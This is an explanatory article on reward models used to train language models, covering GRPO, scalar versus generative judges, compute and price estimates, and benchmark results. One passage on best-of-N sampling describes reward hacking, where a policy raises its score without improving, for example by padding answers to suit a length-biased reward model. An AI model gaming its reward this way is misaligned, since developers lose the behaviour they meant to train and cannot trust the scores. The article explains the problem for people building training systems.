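# Reward models for aligning language models and the compute cost of generating rewards

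## What reward models do and why their judgements differ in cost

A reward model scores or ranks a language model's answers. Developers use the scores to train the language model to give higher-scoring answers, or to pick the best of several answers. The technique grew out of reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), in which people compare pairs of answers and a reward model learns to predict their choices. Some reward models read an answer once and output a number. Others are language models that first write an assessment, sometimes thousands of tokens long (a token is a word or piece of a word), and then give a score. Even when a developer builds both kinds from the same network, a score from the second kind takes many times as much compute as one from the first.

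### The training loop

Researchers call the language model being trained the policy. Lambert (2025) describes the training process in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*. The policy receives a batch of prompts and writes one or more answers, called rollouts, to each. The reward model takes each rollout with its prompt and returns a reward. An optimisation algorithm then adjusts the policy's weights to make highly rewarded rollouts more probable and poorly rewarded ones less so. The process repeats with the updated policy and a new batch, often for thousands of batches. Nobody can compute the rewards in advance, because the current policy must write the answers first. Most set-ups also keep a frozen copy of the original policy and penalise the trained one for drifting far from it.

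The optimiser needs to know how much better an answer was than the policy's usual answer to that prompt, a quantity called the advantage. PPO, the algorithm behind early RLHF, estimates it with an additional large network. Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), which came out of the DeepSeekMath project in 2024, drops that network. It samples a group of answers to one prompt and compares them with each other:

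advantage of an answer = (its reward − mean reward of the group) ÷ standard deviation of the group's rewards

Take four answers to one prompt, with made-up scores out of ten:

| Answer | Score | Score minus mean | Advantage |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | −5 | −1.67 |
| B | 7 | +1 | +0.33 |
| C | 7 | +1 | +0.33 |
| D | 9 | +3 | +1.00 |

The mean is 6. *Klear-Reasoner* (2025) divides by the group size, so the squared differences (25, 1, 1 and 9) average 9 and the standard deviation is 3. The update makes D more likely, B and C slightly more likely, and A much less likely.

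The advantages don't depend on the scale of the scores, so 10, 70, 70 and 90 would give the same result. They also don't depend on anything the four answers have in common. If all four score 7, the policy learns nothing from the prompt. The reward model therefore has to correctly judge the differences between answers from one policy to the same prompt, and those differences can be slight.

An error on one answer also changes the advantages of the others in the group. Suppose the reward model misjudges D and gives it 1. The mean falls to 4, the standard deviation happens to stay at 3, and the advantages become −1, +1, +1 and −1. Training now pushes D, the best answer, down as hard as the worst one, and pushes the two middling answers up three times as hard as before.

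As Lambert discusses, dividing by the standard deviation enlarges the advantages when the scores barely differ. Scores of 7, 7, 7 and 7.1 give the last answer an advantage of 1.73, even if the extra tenth of a point is noise. A variant called Dr. GRPO leaves out the division, but this weakens the signal from hard prompts where only one or two answers succeed. GRPO also tends to use far more answers per prompt than PPO, and each answer needs a reward.

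### Tasks that need no reward model

For some tasks, a short program can supply the reward. For Lambert's example prompt, "What is the sum of all prime numbers less than 20?", a script extracts the final answer, compares it with 77 and returns 1 or 0. For a function that computes Fibonacci numbers, unit tests run the code on known inputs and compare the outputs with the expected ones. These rewards go into the group formula like any others, as *Mechanistically Interpreting the Role of Sample Difficulty in RLVR for LLMs* (2026) sets out. If one answer out of four is correct, it gets an advantage of 1.73 and the other three get −0.58 each. Most training on such tasks uses no learned reward model.

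Many requests to language models can't be checked this way. Lambert's contrasting example is a request to explain opportunity cost, where a scorer has to weigh clarity, accuracy, completeness and helpfulness, and has no string to compare the answer with. *Enhancing Large Language Model Reasoning with Reward Models*, a survey by Liu, Xu and colleagues (2025), adds that a checker needs a reference answer or a specification, which may be expensive to obtain, and that many checkers only report pass or fail at the end of a long solution without locating the mistake. A checker can also be slower than a reward model. The survey mentions CodeScaler, a reward model that ranks candidate programs with much lower latency than running unit tests on them.

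### Scalar reward models

A scalar reward model (also called discriminative) is usually a language model with an added linear layer that turns the network's internal state at the last token into a single number. This layer either replaces the layer that predicts the next token or sits beside it. The model takes the prompt and the answer as input and outputs only this number.

Its training data consist of prompts with two answers each, one that an annotator chose and one that the annotator rejected. The standard training objective comes from a 1952 statistical model of paired comparisons by Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry, which turns a difference in scores into a probability:

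P(chosen answer wins) = σ(r_chosen − r_rejected), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

loss = −log σ(r_chosen − r_rejected)

If the two scores are equal, the predicted probability is 0.5 and the loss is 0.69. If the chosen answer scores two points higher, the probability is 0.88 and the loss is 0.13, while if the rejected answer scores two points higher, the loss is 2.13. Training therefore raises the scores of chosen answers relative to rejected ones. Since the loss depends only on the difference between the scores, a score of 3.2 is meaningful only relative to the score of another answer to the same prompt. GRPO also uses only these relative scores.

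Those pairs are the scorer's only source of information about quality beyond what the underlying language model already contained. In *RewardBench 2*, Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues (2025) trained scalar models on a set of 270,000 pairs, a set of 80,000, and both combined. The larger set helped more with factual accuracy, and the smaller set helped more with safety and staying on topic.

### Generative reward models

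A generative reward model, or judge, is a language model that writes its judgement as text. A program then extracts a score or a preference from that text. The simplest version needs no special training. In a widely copied 2023 prompt, written for the chat benchmark MT-Bench, a general-purpose model is given a question and two answers. It must write a short comparison and then a verdict in a fixed format, with one letter for the first answer, another for the second and a third for a tie.

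*Generative Reward Models* (Mahan, Phung and colleagues, 2024), an early study, shows such judgements in full. In one example, the user asks for two animal species that live in the ocean. The first answer is "Dolphin and shark"; the second lists sharks, whales and dolphins. The researchers trained a judge on preference data, and its critique first marks the first answer down for lack of detail. The critique then points out that the question asked for two species and the second answer gives three, and the judge chooses the first answer. The critique from an ordinary language model without that training describes the second answer's list as more comprehensive.

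Developers can get a numerical reward from a model that generates text by asking it for a rating, reading off the probability it assigns to a word such as "Yes", or counting its verdicts over repeated samples. Some judges first write a rubric, a list of criteria for the particular prompt, and then assess the answer against it. Mahan and colleagues also trained a version that names the better answer without writing a critique, and it needs little more compute to run than a scalar model of the same size. The compute depends on how much text the model writes, whether it is called generative or scalar.

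Both kinds of reward model can score answers pointwise, giving each its own score, or pairwise, picking the better of two. A scalar model normally learns from pairs but scores pointwise. Pointwise scores go straight into the advantage formula, while pairwise verdicts must first be converted, for instance by counting wins. The number of possible pairs also grows quickly, from 6 for four answers to 120 for sixteen. However, comparing two answers can be easier than placing one on an absolute scale. Malik and colleagues tested judges by asking for the best of four answers and by asking for a separate rating of each, and reported whichever worked better for each model.

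### Best-of-N and reward hacking

Reward models are also useful after training. In best-of-N sampling, the policy writes N answers to a prompt, the reward model scores them all, and the user sees only the one with the highest score. This is a form of inference-time scaling, which uses more compute when the model is run to get better output, and it leaves the policy's weights unchanged. The usual baseline is self-consistency, which samples many solutions and takes the most common final answer, without a reward model. Self-consistency fails when the policy's most frequent answer is wrong, but a good reward model can still pick out a correct answer that appeared once in sixteen attempts.

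A bad reward model will pick out the wrong answers. Choosing the highest-scoring of many answers finds good ones, but also ones that the reward model overrates. Training has the same effect more strongly, because every update moves the policy towards whatever scored well. The result is reward hacking, where the policy raises its reward without getting better at what the reward was meant to measure. A familiar example is a policy that pads its answers because the reward model favours length. The penalty for drifting from the original policy limits the damage but does not correct the scores.

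### Prefill and decoding

Some judgements take more compute than others because language models process a request in two phases. In prefill, the model reads the whole input in parallel and stores intermediate results for every token in a key-value cache. In decoding, it writes the output one token at a time, because each token depends on the ones before it. A scalar reward model needs only prefill, while a judge that writes a critique also needs decoding.

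Per token, the arithmetic is about the same either way, roughly two operations for each of the model's parameters. The time is not, because a chip also has to fetch those parameters from memory. Engineers describe the limit with the roofline model:

attainable speed = min(P, B × I)

P is the chip's peak arithmetic speed, B its memory bandwidth, and I the number of operations it performs per byte fetched. A parameter in the usual 16-bit format occupies two bytes and is used in one multiplication and one addition per token, so I is about 1 when the model decodes a single text. When the model reads a 2,000-token input, a step called prefill, each parameter serves 2,000 tokens per fetch and I is about 2,000. Prefill keeps the arithmetic units busy, but *AI Hardware Accelerators for Large Language Models* (2026) explains that decoding leaves them idle much of the time. A count of operations alone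 will therefore understate the chip time needed for a written judgement.

*A Systematic Characterization of LLM Inference on GPUs* (Wang, Xiao and colleagues, 2025) measured the two phases, reading the input and writing the output (decoding), on Nvidia A100 chips. With a 7-billion-parameter model, writing 128 tokens took longer than reading the input until the input reached about 2,000 tokens, when the two took equal time. The time per written token stayed largely stable as inputs grew, so on the same set-up a 1,280-token critique would take about ten times as long to write as a 2,000-token prompt and answer would take to read. Energy use rose in proportion to the length of the output. For models that reason at length before answering, *Understanding Inference Scaling for LLMs* (2026) found that decoding accounts for almost the whole run.

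Batching recovers some of the lost efficiency. A training run has many answers to judge at once, so the server can decode a few hundred critiques together, and each fetch of the parameters serves all of them. Wang and colleagues found that larger batches increase total output, with diminishing returns, but make each text take longer. But each critique has its own key-value cache, which the chip must read for every new token, however large the batch.

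### What the extra compute is for

A scalar reward model takes little compute to run, but it learns what a good answer is mainly from its preference pairs. On inputs unlike those pairs (out-of-distribution inputs), its scores can be wrong without any visible sign, because they come with no explanation. Liu and colleagues conclude that many reward models, especially scalar ones, still become less reliable when the subject, difficulty or solution format shifts. A judge that reasons in text can use more of its underlying language model's abilities, but it needs more compute to decode the tokens. In mathematics and coding, the survey reports, models that solve problems well also tend to judge solutions well.

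The purchase does not always pay off. Lambert notes that generative reward models tend to trail the scalar kind on reward-model benchmarks, so a good deal depends on what a benchmark contains and how close it lies to the scalar models' training data. Five of them come up repeatedly:

- **RewardBench** (2024) tests whether a reward model prefers the better of two answers in chat, reasoning and safety.
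- **RewardBench 2** (2025) mostly asks for the one right answer among four, across factuality, precise instruction following, mathematics, safety, staying on topic, and questions with several equally valid answers.
- **RM-Bench** (2024) tests whether a reward model notices small errors and resists differences in style and length.
- **PPE**, or Preference Proxy Evaluations (2024), tests agreement with human votes from the Chatbot Arena website and, separately, the ability to tell correct from incorrect answers to five existing benchmarks.
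- **JudgeBench** tests judges on difficult pairs of answers in knowledge, reasoning, mathematics and coding.

Accuracies on RewardBench and RewardBench 2 are not comparable, because guessing gets 50% when there are two answers and 25% when there are four. An accuracy of 60% is therefore weak on RewardBench but respectable on the harder parts of RewardBench 2, where Malik and colleagues found leading models below 40% on precise instruction following.

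## Estimating the compute bill for rewards

What a developer pays for rewards depends on how often the reward model runs as well as on the cost of each judgement, and the developer can estimate both before choosing a model. For reinforcement learning, Liu and colleagues give a simple formula:

cost of rewards ≈ iterations × prompts × rollouts per prompt × cost per judgement

A run of 1,000 iterations, with 128 prompts per iteration and 16 rollouts per prompt, needs 2,048,000 judgements if the reward model scores each answer once, and more if it compares answers in pairs. Training and maintaining the reward model are separate expenses. The policy's answers drift away from the reward model's training data, so somebody has to keep monitoring the scores, and perhaps collect new labels and retrain the reward model.

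Iterations, prompts and rollouts usually follow from what the policy needs, so the choice of reward model mainly affects the last factor. Counting two FLOPs (arithmetic operations) per parameter for every token that a model reads or writes gives

FLOPs per judgement ≈ 2 × P × (tokens read + critiques × tokens per critique)

where P is the reward model's number of parameters. For a scalar model, the number of critiques is zero. For a judge that samples several critiques of the same answer, the formula assumes that the server reads the prompt and answer once and reuses the stored results. It leaves out the extra arithmetic that goes into relating each token to all the earlier ones, so it is too low for very long texts.

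### One training step

As an example, a policy with P = 8 billion parameters might receive 500-token prompts and generate 1,000-token answers. With 128 prompts per step and 16 rollouts per prompt, it generates 2,048 answers per step. The update takes about 6P FLOPs for each prompt and answer token, with about 2P for the forward pass and 4P for the backward pass.

| Work in one step | Tokens processed | FLOPs | Relative to writing and updating |
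|---|---|---|---|
| Policy writes the answers | 2.0 million | 3.3 × 10¹⁶ | |
| Policy update | 3.1 million | 1.5 × 10¹⁷ | |
| 8B scalar model | 3.1 million | 4.9 × 10¹⁶ | 27% |
| 8B judge, one 1,000-token critique per answer | 5.1 million | 8.2 × 10¹⁶ | 45% |
| 8B judge, 32 critiques per answer | 68.6 million | 1.1 × 10¹⁸ | 609% |

Processing the prompts adds only about 3% to the compute used to generate the answers, since the server processes each prompt once for all 16 rollouts. A frozen reference copy of the policy, if the run uses one, takes as much compute as the scalar model, because it also processes every answer.

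Generating one critique takes only two-thirds more FLOPs than producing a score with a scalar model of the same size. Sampling 32 critiques takes about six times as many FLOPs as writing the answers and updating the policy combined. Compute also grows with the size of the reward model. A 1-billion-parameter scalar model would add about 3% to the step's FLOPs, while a 72-billion-parameter judge writing one critique per answer would need four times as many FLOPs as writing the answers and updating the policy.

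Some reward models score each step of a solution instead of the whole answer. *Performance Foundations of Parallel & Distributed Reasoning Language Models* (2026) warns that these process reward models can need much more compute, because they may require several forward passes or a tree search. Liu and colleagues describe one kind that processes the solution once and outputs a score at the end of every step, which takes no more compute than producing a single score. Another kind starts again from the prompt for each step and processes everything up to the end of that step. With a 500-token prompt and ten steps of 100 tokens, it processes 10,500 tokens instead of 1,500, unless the server reuses its earlier computation.

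### Published comparisons

The measured gap between scalar models and judges ranges from about twofold to about a thousandfold. Liu and colleagues collected figures from three works. *Structural Reward Model* (Liu, Liang and colleagues, 2025) timed its scoring system against generative judges. *RLBFF* (2025) compared a scalar model that takes the user's criteria as part of its input with judges that reason about such criteria in writing. *CAMEL* (Zhu, Xu and colleagues, 2026) counted the output tokens of a model that answers with a single letter and of a 32-billion-parameter reasoning judge from *RM-R1* (2025).

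| Comparison | Cheaper model | Judge | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Liu, Liang and colleagues, public data | 18.7 s per 1,000 samples | 92.5 s per 1,000 samples | 4.95 |
| Liu, Liang and colleagues, industrial data | 21.3 s per 1,000 samples | 106.1 s per 1,000 samples | 4.98 |
| *RLBFF* | under 0.1 s per task | over 10 s per task | over 100 |
| Zhu and colleagues, RewardBench | 1 output token | about 900 output tokens | about 900 |
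| Zhu and colleagues, RM-Bench | 1 output token | about 1,100 output tokens | about 1,100 |

These ratios measure different things, and the models that use less compute also differ from one another. In Liu, Liang and colleagues' system, five 8-billion-parameter models first write notes on an answer's meaning, background, factual accuracy, style and quality. A scalar model then reads the notes together with the answer. Their efficiency comparison is between this whole system and judges, so the 18.7 seconds probably include the time spent writing the notes, and a plain scalar model would be faster.

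The ratio of 900 is misleading in the other direction because it leaves out the input that both models must process. Suppose the question and the two answers total 2,000 tokens. The single-letter model has 14 billion parameters and processes 2,001 tokens, which takes 5.6 × 10¹³ FLOPs. The 32-billion-parameter judge processes 2,900 tokens, which takes 1.9 × 10¹⁴ FLOPs. The judge therefore needs 3.3 times as much compute, mostly because it is larger. If both models had the same number of parameters, the ratio would be 1.45.

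A developer who budgeted on 1.45 would run out of money, though, because FLOPs take no account of how poorly decoding uses the hardware.

### From FLOPs to chip time

The worked step shows how large this effect can be. Suppose the 8-billion-parameter judge runs on a chip with 80 GB of memory, a bandwidth of 3.3 terabytes per second and a peak speed of 10¹⁵ FLOPs per second, which is roughly an Nvidia H100. Its parameters take up 16 GB. In a common design for models of this size (32 layers, each storing eight keys and eight values of 128 numbers for every token), the key-value cache needs

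2 × 32 × 8 × 128 numbers × 2 bytes ≈ 0.13 MB per token

or 0.33 GB for the 2,500 tokens of one judgement. The 64 GB left over can therefore hold about 195 judgements at once.

The chip has to fetch the parameters and all 195 caches each time it adds one token to each of 195 critiques. This fetch averages about 67 GB and takes 20 milliseconds. At a thousand tokens per critique, the 195 critiques take 20 seconds, and all 2,048 take about 210 seconds. The chip does arithmetic at only 15% of its peak speed during this time.

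Reading the prompts and answers takes about 100 seconds at half of peak speed, and a scalar model does nothing else. The judge takes about 310 seconds in total, a little over three times as long, although it uses only 1.7 times as many FLOPs. This is close to a best case for the judge, since it assumes full batches and perfect use of the memory bandwidth.

The time for a single judgement (its latency) gives a far larger ratio. *Think Twice* (2025) reports latencies on two H100s:

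- 0.015 seconds for a 7-billion-parameter scalar model
- 0.25 seconds for a 70-billion-parameter scalar model
- 5.1 seconds for a 7-billion-parameter judge
- 10.3 seconds for a 32-billion-parameter judge

At 7 billion parameters, the judge takes 340 times as long as a scalar model of the same size, and 20 times as long as a scalar model ten times its size. These figures are latencies, and the times per task in *RLBFF* presumably are too. Latency measures the wait for a judgement, but the bill depends on how many judgements share the chip during that wait. In the worked step, a critique takes 20 seconds to write but uses only a tenth of a second of chip time, because the chip is writing 194 others at the same time. More chips would finish the batch sooner but would do little to speed up any one critique.

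### How much the task matters

Wang, Wu and colleagues (2026) provide the most useful measurements for a buyer in *Multi-Head ProbeRM*. They ran scalar models and judges through whole benchmarks on the same two Nvidia V100s, an older type of chip. The table compares Skywork, an 8-billion-parameter scalar model, with two 7-billion-parameter RM-R1 judges. One judge started from an ordinary Qwen chat model and the other from a Qwen model trained to imitate DeepSeek's long reasoning.

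| Test set | Skywork | RM-R1 (chat) | RM-R1 (long reasoning) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 pairs from educational apps | 779 s | 1,466 s (1.9×) | 2,122 s (2.7×) |
| JudgeBench, 620 pairs | 158 s | 8,020 s (51×) | 46,308 s (293×) |
| RM-Bench, 11,943 pairs | 443 s | 62,340 s (141×) | 101,521 s (229×) |

Although the models and chips are the same in every row, the ratio ranges from 2 to almost 300. Part of the gap on RM-Bench comes from the pairwise format, because a scalar model can cover all 11,943 pairs by scoring 7,962 answers once each. On the educational pairs, Skywork took three times as long per pair as on JudgeBench, which suggests long dialogues. The judges took only one or two seconds per pair there, against 13 and 75 seconds on JudgeBench, so they probably wrote very little. The ratio is smaller when inputs are long and critiques are short, and larger when hard problems lead to long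 reasoning. Timing a few hundred of one's own prompts is therefore more reliable than using a multiplier from a paper.

The slowest judge was also the least accurate of the three on JudgeBench, picking the right answer 34% of the time, compared with 61% for Skywork and 62% for the other judge. Random guessing would be right 50% of the time, so many of the slowest judge's verdicts were probably unusable, and a developer would still have paid to generate them.

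Wang, Wu and colleagues built a model that applies a judge's criteria without writing out an evaluation. It reads an answer once and outputs scores for accuracy, compliance, clarity, coverage and fidelity, which it learned to predict from the ratings of two large language models. The 8-billion-parameter version took 1,997 seconds in total on these three test sets and RewardBench 2, while the scalar models took between 1,626 and 1,806 seconds.

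### Waiting and idle chips

In the simplest training set-up, the policy's chips sit idle while the judge scores its outputs. *RM-R1* proposes starting the next batch of rollouts while the judge scores the current one, and argues that this would remove nearly all the waiting because writing and judging often take a similar time on complex tasks. *Think Twice* makes the same case for asynchronous training, in which generating rewards and updating the policy run separately. Both arguments concern time, but the judge still needs its own chips, and if it takes as long as the rollouts, it needs about as many chips as they do.

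Those chips may then sit idle. *RollArt* (2025) describes a run that trained an 8-billion-parameter policy on software engineering tasks, with 32 Nvidia H800s for rollouts and rewards. The researchers reserved four of them for a 7-billion-parameter reward model. Those four averaged 7.4% utilisation, so about a third of one chip could have handled the work. The reward model works in bursts because it has nothing to score until the policy finishes its answers.

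Putting the reward model on the same chips as the policy avoids the idle time, but the two compete for memory and key-value cache, which slows both down. *RollArt* recommends a shared pool of chips that a run uses only while it has answers to score. This works well for reward models because their parameters don't change while the policy trains, so a run can use any copy. A small team that rents its chips by the month can't easily do this, so each judgement may cost it many times the estimate based on FLOPs.

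Few papers report how much compute rewards add to a whole training run. *SHE* (2025), which trains a model to rate how well products match a shopper's search, is an exception. Adding a reward model that scores each reasoning step raised total training compute to about 1.5 times that of standard methods.

### Judging hours in a published project

*Checklists Are Better Than Reward Models For Aligning Language Models* (2025) gives an unusually complete account of the compute used for judging. The researchers wrote a checklist of yes-or-no requirements for each of 130,000 user instructions. The 7-billion-parameter policy generated two answers to each instruction. A 72-billion-parameter judge then rated each answer from 0 to 100 on every checklist item, and the researchers averaged 25 sampled ratings per item to reduce noise. They trained the policy on the resulting preferences.

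| Ratings per checklist item | Hours on eight H100s | Chip-hours |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 32 | 256 |
| 5 | 40 | 320 |
| 10 | 72 | 576 |
| 25 | 92 | 736 |

Training each model took about three hours on the same machine, or 24 chip-hours. Judging took about 30 times as long with 25 ratings per item, and more than ten times as long even with three. If an H100 rents for $2.50 an hour, judging cost $1,840 and training cost $60. The judge had ten times as many parameters as the policy and scored every answer once for each item on its checklist, so the bill would have been high even without repeated sampling.

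Sampling eight times as many ratings took less than three times as long, probably because the judge reads the prompt and answer only once. Five ratings gave similar results to 25 on two of the three instruction-following benchmarks. Using 25 helped consistently only on the third, which has more difficult and ambiguous constraints.

The researchers kept only the 40% of pairs whose two answers differed most on at least one requirement. They had to judge every pair before choosing which to keep, so they judged an average of 2.5 pairs for each one used in training.

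In this project, the answers were judged once, before training began. The same judgements can therefore be used to train several models, and the researchers could have spread the judging over as many weeks as they liked. A reinforcement learning run needs fresh judgements at every step, so they can't be shared between models or prepared in advance.

### Prices of commercial graders

Developers who don't run their own chips can pay a provider to train the policy and supply the rewards. OpenAI's service calls any source of rewards a grader, whether it is a short program or a language model. OpenAI's *Billing guide for the Reinforcement Fine Tuning API* lists a price of $100 per hour for training o4-mini. Customers pay for the time spent generating answers, grading them and updating the weights. A grader that is a program adds no other charge, but if the grader is one of OpenAI's language models,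 the customer also pays for its tokens at the normal rates.

The customer therefore pays for a slow judge in both training time and tokens. According to the guide, a reasoning model may take ten times as long to grade as a model that doesn't reason. Suppose a four-hour run costs $400 in training time and spends 10% of its time on grading with a non-reasoning model. With a reasoning grader that takes ten times as long, the run would last 7.6 hours and cost $760, before any charge for tokens.

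To estimate the token charge for the worked step, assume for illustration that a grader costs $0.50 per million tokens read and $2 per million written. One critique of each of the 2,048 answers costs $1.54 for reading and $4.10 for writing, or about $5,600 over 1,000 steps. With 32 critiques per answer, the bill is about $133,000 if the customer pays for the input only once per answer. Providers generally charge several times more for output than for input, so token prices reflect the inefficiency of decoding better than FLOPs do. At these rates, a critique costs 3.7 times as much as reading alone, which is close to the ratio in chip time.

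These services may not last long. OpenAI is winding down its fine-tuning platform, according to its developer page *Reinforcement fine-tuning*. New users can no longer join, and existing users can start training jobs only for the coming months. Microsoft's *Reinforcement fine-tuning* still lists o4-mini as generally available on Azure, with GPT-5 in private preview. Customers who resume a paused job there should monitor it, because no further cost-based limit applies.

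### Falling token prices

Dollar prices go out of date quickly. The research group Epoch AI estimated in *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology* (September 2026) that the cost of reaching a given benchmark score falls about 13-fold a year. In one of its examples, the cost of scoring 75% on a PhD-level science test fell from 30 cents a question to 0.04 cents in less than a year and a half.

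How fast prices fall depends heavily on the task. *The Price of Progress* (2025) cites one estimate that token prices at a fixed level of performance fall by a factor of 10 to 1,000 a year. It also cites a study in which the cost of a correct solution fell 24.5-fold a year on the mathematics benchmark MATH 500, but only 3.2-fold on the harder AIME 2024. The cost of judging difficult answers may fall at a rate closer to the one for AIME.

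At Epoch AI's rate, the $133,000 for 32 critiques per answer would fall to about $10,000 within a year, and many more developers could afford heavy judging. Judging might not become a smaller share of the budget, though, because the policy's tokens get cheaper too. Better chips and serving software lower both costs. Prices also fall because smaller models can now do what only large ones could do before, and the effect of this on judging's share depends on which model the developer replaces.

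In the worked step, the 32 critiques account for 86% of the FLOPs. Replacing the 8-billion-parameter judge with an equally good 2-billion-parameter one would cut the judge's share to 60%. If a 2-billion-parameter policy were also good enough, using it would raise the share back to 86%. Many developers will instead put the saved compute into a stronger policy. This lowers the judge's share, but only if the older judge can still spot the newer policy's mistakes.

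Lower token prices also don't change how much other work a developer could do with the compute used for a judgement. The FLOPs for one training step with 32 critiques per answer would cover nearly five steps with one critique per answer, even if the price of every token fell to a thirteenth of its current level.

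## Choosing a reward model that must cover many domains

Developers often train one policy on mathematics, code, factual questions, fiction and safety, and they need rewards for all of these. A scalar model that takes little compute to run may be excellent on some subjects and nearly useless on others. The developer can use a judge that reasons about every answer, which takes more compute for each judgement, or do extra training once to make a low-compute scorer cover more subjects. The better choice depends on the subjects, the number of judgements and the labels that already exist.

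### How accuracy falls on unfamiliar data

The survey by Liu and colleagues collects measurements of how much accuracy reward models lose when the style, difficulty or subject changes.

Changes in wording and style moderately reduce a reward model's accuracy. Levine and colleagues tested a reward model that was right 72.3% of the time on familiar prompts and answers. Its accuracy fell to 70.3% when they translated the prompts into other languages, and to 65.7% when they replaced some words in the answers with random ones.

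A reward model built for one subject can be of little use in another. Zeng and colleagues weighted the votes in self-consistency using scores from a reward model that scores the steps of mathematical solutions. Compared with unweighted voting, this raised accuracy by 4.8 points in mathematics, 2.9 in physics and 2.0 in chemistry. In biology, law, philosophy and history, the gain was under 0.4 points, although the reward model took just as much compute to run.

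Judges that reason in writing tend to do better than scalar models built from the same network. The survey collects comparisons from two research groups, who used each kind of model to pick the best of several answers. On unfamiliar tests the judges led by 3 to 9 points, for example 73% against 64% on graduate-level physics questions. But they also led by 2 to 8 points on familiar tests, so they may be better at checking solutions whether or not the subject is new. Most of these tests were in mathematics, science and code, where reasoning helps most.

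Adding training data for the missing subjects also helps, but according to the survey, this mostly protects against shifts the developer anticipated.

### GRAM and the value of generative training

Part of the advantage of generative reward models does not come from written reasoning. In *GRAM* (June 2025), Wang, Gan and colleagues trained a generative reward model that reads two answers and outputs a single token, A or B, without writing a critique.

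They trained it in two stages. In the first, the model learned to write two different answers to each of 400,000 prompts. This stage needs no preference labels and is meant to teach the model what answers to a prompt look like and how they vary. In the second, the model learned from labelled pairs to identify the better answer.

The second stage also used label smoothing, which tells the model to put 90% of the probability on the labelled winner instead of 100%. If z_A and z_B are the model's raw scores for the two tokens and A is the labelled winner, the loss works out as

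loss = −log σ(z_A − z_B) + ε × (z_A − z_B), with ε = 0.1

The first term is the Bradley–Terry loss that scalar models use. On its own, it keeps falling as the gap between the scores widens, so training pushes the model to become ever more certain, even about wrong labels. The added term penalizes wide gaps, so the loss is now lowest when σ(z_A − z_B) = 0.9, a gap of about 2.2.

The researchers compared GRAM with other models that they built from the same 8-billion-parameter Llama model and trained on the same preference data. That data came from Unified-Feedback, so the Unified-Feedback test set resembles the training data. HHH-Alignment tests whether a model prefers helpful, honest and harmless answers.

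| Reward model | Unified-Feedback (familiar) | RewardBench (unfamiliar) | HHH-Alignment (unfamiliar) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scalar | 69.3% | 74.1% | 76.0% |
| Scalar, with regularisation | 72.7% | 77.4% | 79.7% |
| Generative, second stage only | 66.8% | 80.0% | 80.3% |
| GRAM | 70.4% | 85.1% | 85.4% |

The plain scalar model beat the plain generative one on familiar data but lost to it on unfamiliar data, and the same happened with a 3-billion-parameter model. Wang, Gan and colleagues describe their first experiment on this as preliminary. The familiar test set has only 1,000 examples, so its 2.5-point gap is weak evidence, but the gap of about 6 points on RewardBench is more convincing. They argue that the ranking loss gives a scalar model such a strong signal that it overfits, while predicting a token from a long prompt with two answers is a noisier task that forces the model to learn something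 more general. They did not test this explanation separately.

Scalar models also picked worse answers when given too many candidates. The researchers tested this with best-of-N sampling, using a separate reward model trained on data close to the test prompts to score the chosen answers. Scores for the baseline models' choices began to fall at around 50 candidates, while GRAM largely avoided the decline.

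GRAM still takes more compute than a scalar model. To score one answer, it compares the answer with a reference answer in both orders and averages the two probabilities. With a 500-token prompt and 1,000-token answers, it processes up to 5,000 tokens instead of 1,500. This takes up to 3.3 times the compute, but all of it is prefill, which uses the chip efficiently.

GRAM is most attractive to developers who have few labels in a new domain. After fine-tuning on 3,000 labelled pairs of summaries, it reached 75.6% accuracy, close to the 77.8% of a model trained on 92,000. Unlabelled text from the domain also helped. With 5,000 labelled pairs, accuracy was 56.5% without the first stage, 67.4% when the first stage left out summaries, and 74.7% when it used only summaries.

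### Rankings by domain

The model with the highest average score on a benchmark may be the wrong one for a particular job. These are some of the results, in per cent, that Malik and colleagues report on RewardBench 2. Skywork-Reward-V2 and INF-ORM are scalar models, and the other three are judges.

| Domain | Skywork-Reward-V2, 8B | LMUnit, 72B | Gemini 2.5 Pro | Claude Opus 4 | INF-ORM, 70B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
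| Factuality | 84.6 | 87.2 | 75.5 | 82.7 | 74.1 |
| Precise instructions | 66.3 | 54.4 | 61.9 | 41.9 | 41.9 |
| Maths | 77.6 | 72.7 | 89.8 | 74.9 | 69.9 |
| Safety | 96.7 | 91.3 | 88.1 | 89.5 | 96.4 |
| Staying on topic | 98.4 | 96.8 | 80.5 | 86.2 | 90.3 |
| Ties | 81.2 | 90.1 | 81.1 | 83.7 | 86.2 |
| Average | 84.1 | 82.1 | 79.5 | 76.5 | 76.5 |

The average gives each domain the same weight. If 80% of a developer's prompts are mathematical and 20% are factual, weighting the scores to match gives Gemini 2.5 Pro about 87% and Skywork-Reward-V2 about 79%, reversing their order. Small gaps deserve little attention because some domains have few questions. The precise instructions domain has 160, so the 4-point gap there between Skywork-Reward-V2 and Gemini could be chance, but their 12-point gap in mathematics probably isn't. These judges date from 2025, and newer ones may do better.

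JudgeBench shows a similar split. OpenAI's o3-mini, set to its highest reasoning effort, judged 100% of the coding pairs and 90% of the reasoning pairs correctly, compared with 79% and 76% for the scalar model Skywork-Reward-V2. On knowledge questions, Skywork-Reward-V2 led by 77% to 68%. Raising o3-mini's effort from low to high added 20 points in reasoning but less than 5 in knowledge, because more reasoning can help a judge check a proof but can't supply a fact it never learned.

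For mathematics and code, a developer can screen judges by testing how well the judges solve the problems themselves. In their survey, Liu and colleagues asked ten language models to mark solutions. On the mathematical ones, o3 was right 87% of the time and an 8-billion-parameter Llama model 60%, broadly in line with how well they solve such problems. However, GPT-4o solved only about 12% of problems from a hard competition but marked 75% of solutions correctly, more than some models that were much better at solving them, so the screen is imperfect.

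Even very capable models can be poor judges. When only one of four answers followed an exact instruction, such as avoiding the letter u, Claude Opus 4 picked it 42% of the time, compared with 25% for guessing. Malik and colleagues used programs to check which answers followed the instruction. Developers can use the same kind of program to reward a model for following such instructions, which avoids a judge model's errors and the compute needed to run it.

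### Why the top scorer may not suit the policy

Even a high score in the right domain doesn't guarantee a good training run. Malik and colleagues first used 113 reward models to pick the best of 16 answers, and the models' scores on RewardBench 2 correlated strongly (0.87) with their success at this. They then trained the policy Tulu 3 8B SFT with PPO, using each of 17 reward models in turn. Among reward models from the same family as the policy, those scoring anywhere from 49.8 to 68.5 produced about equally good policies.

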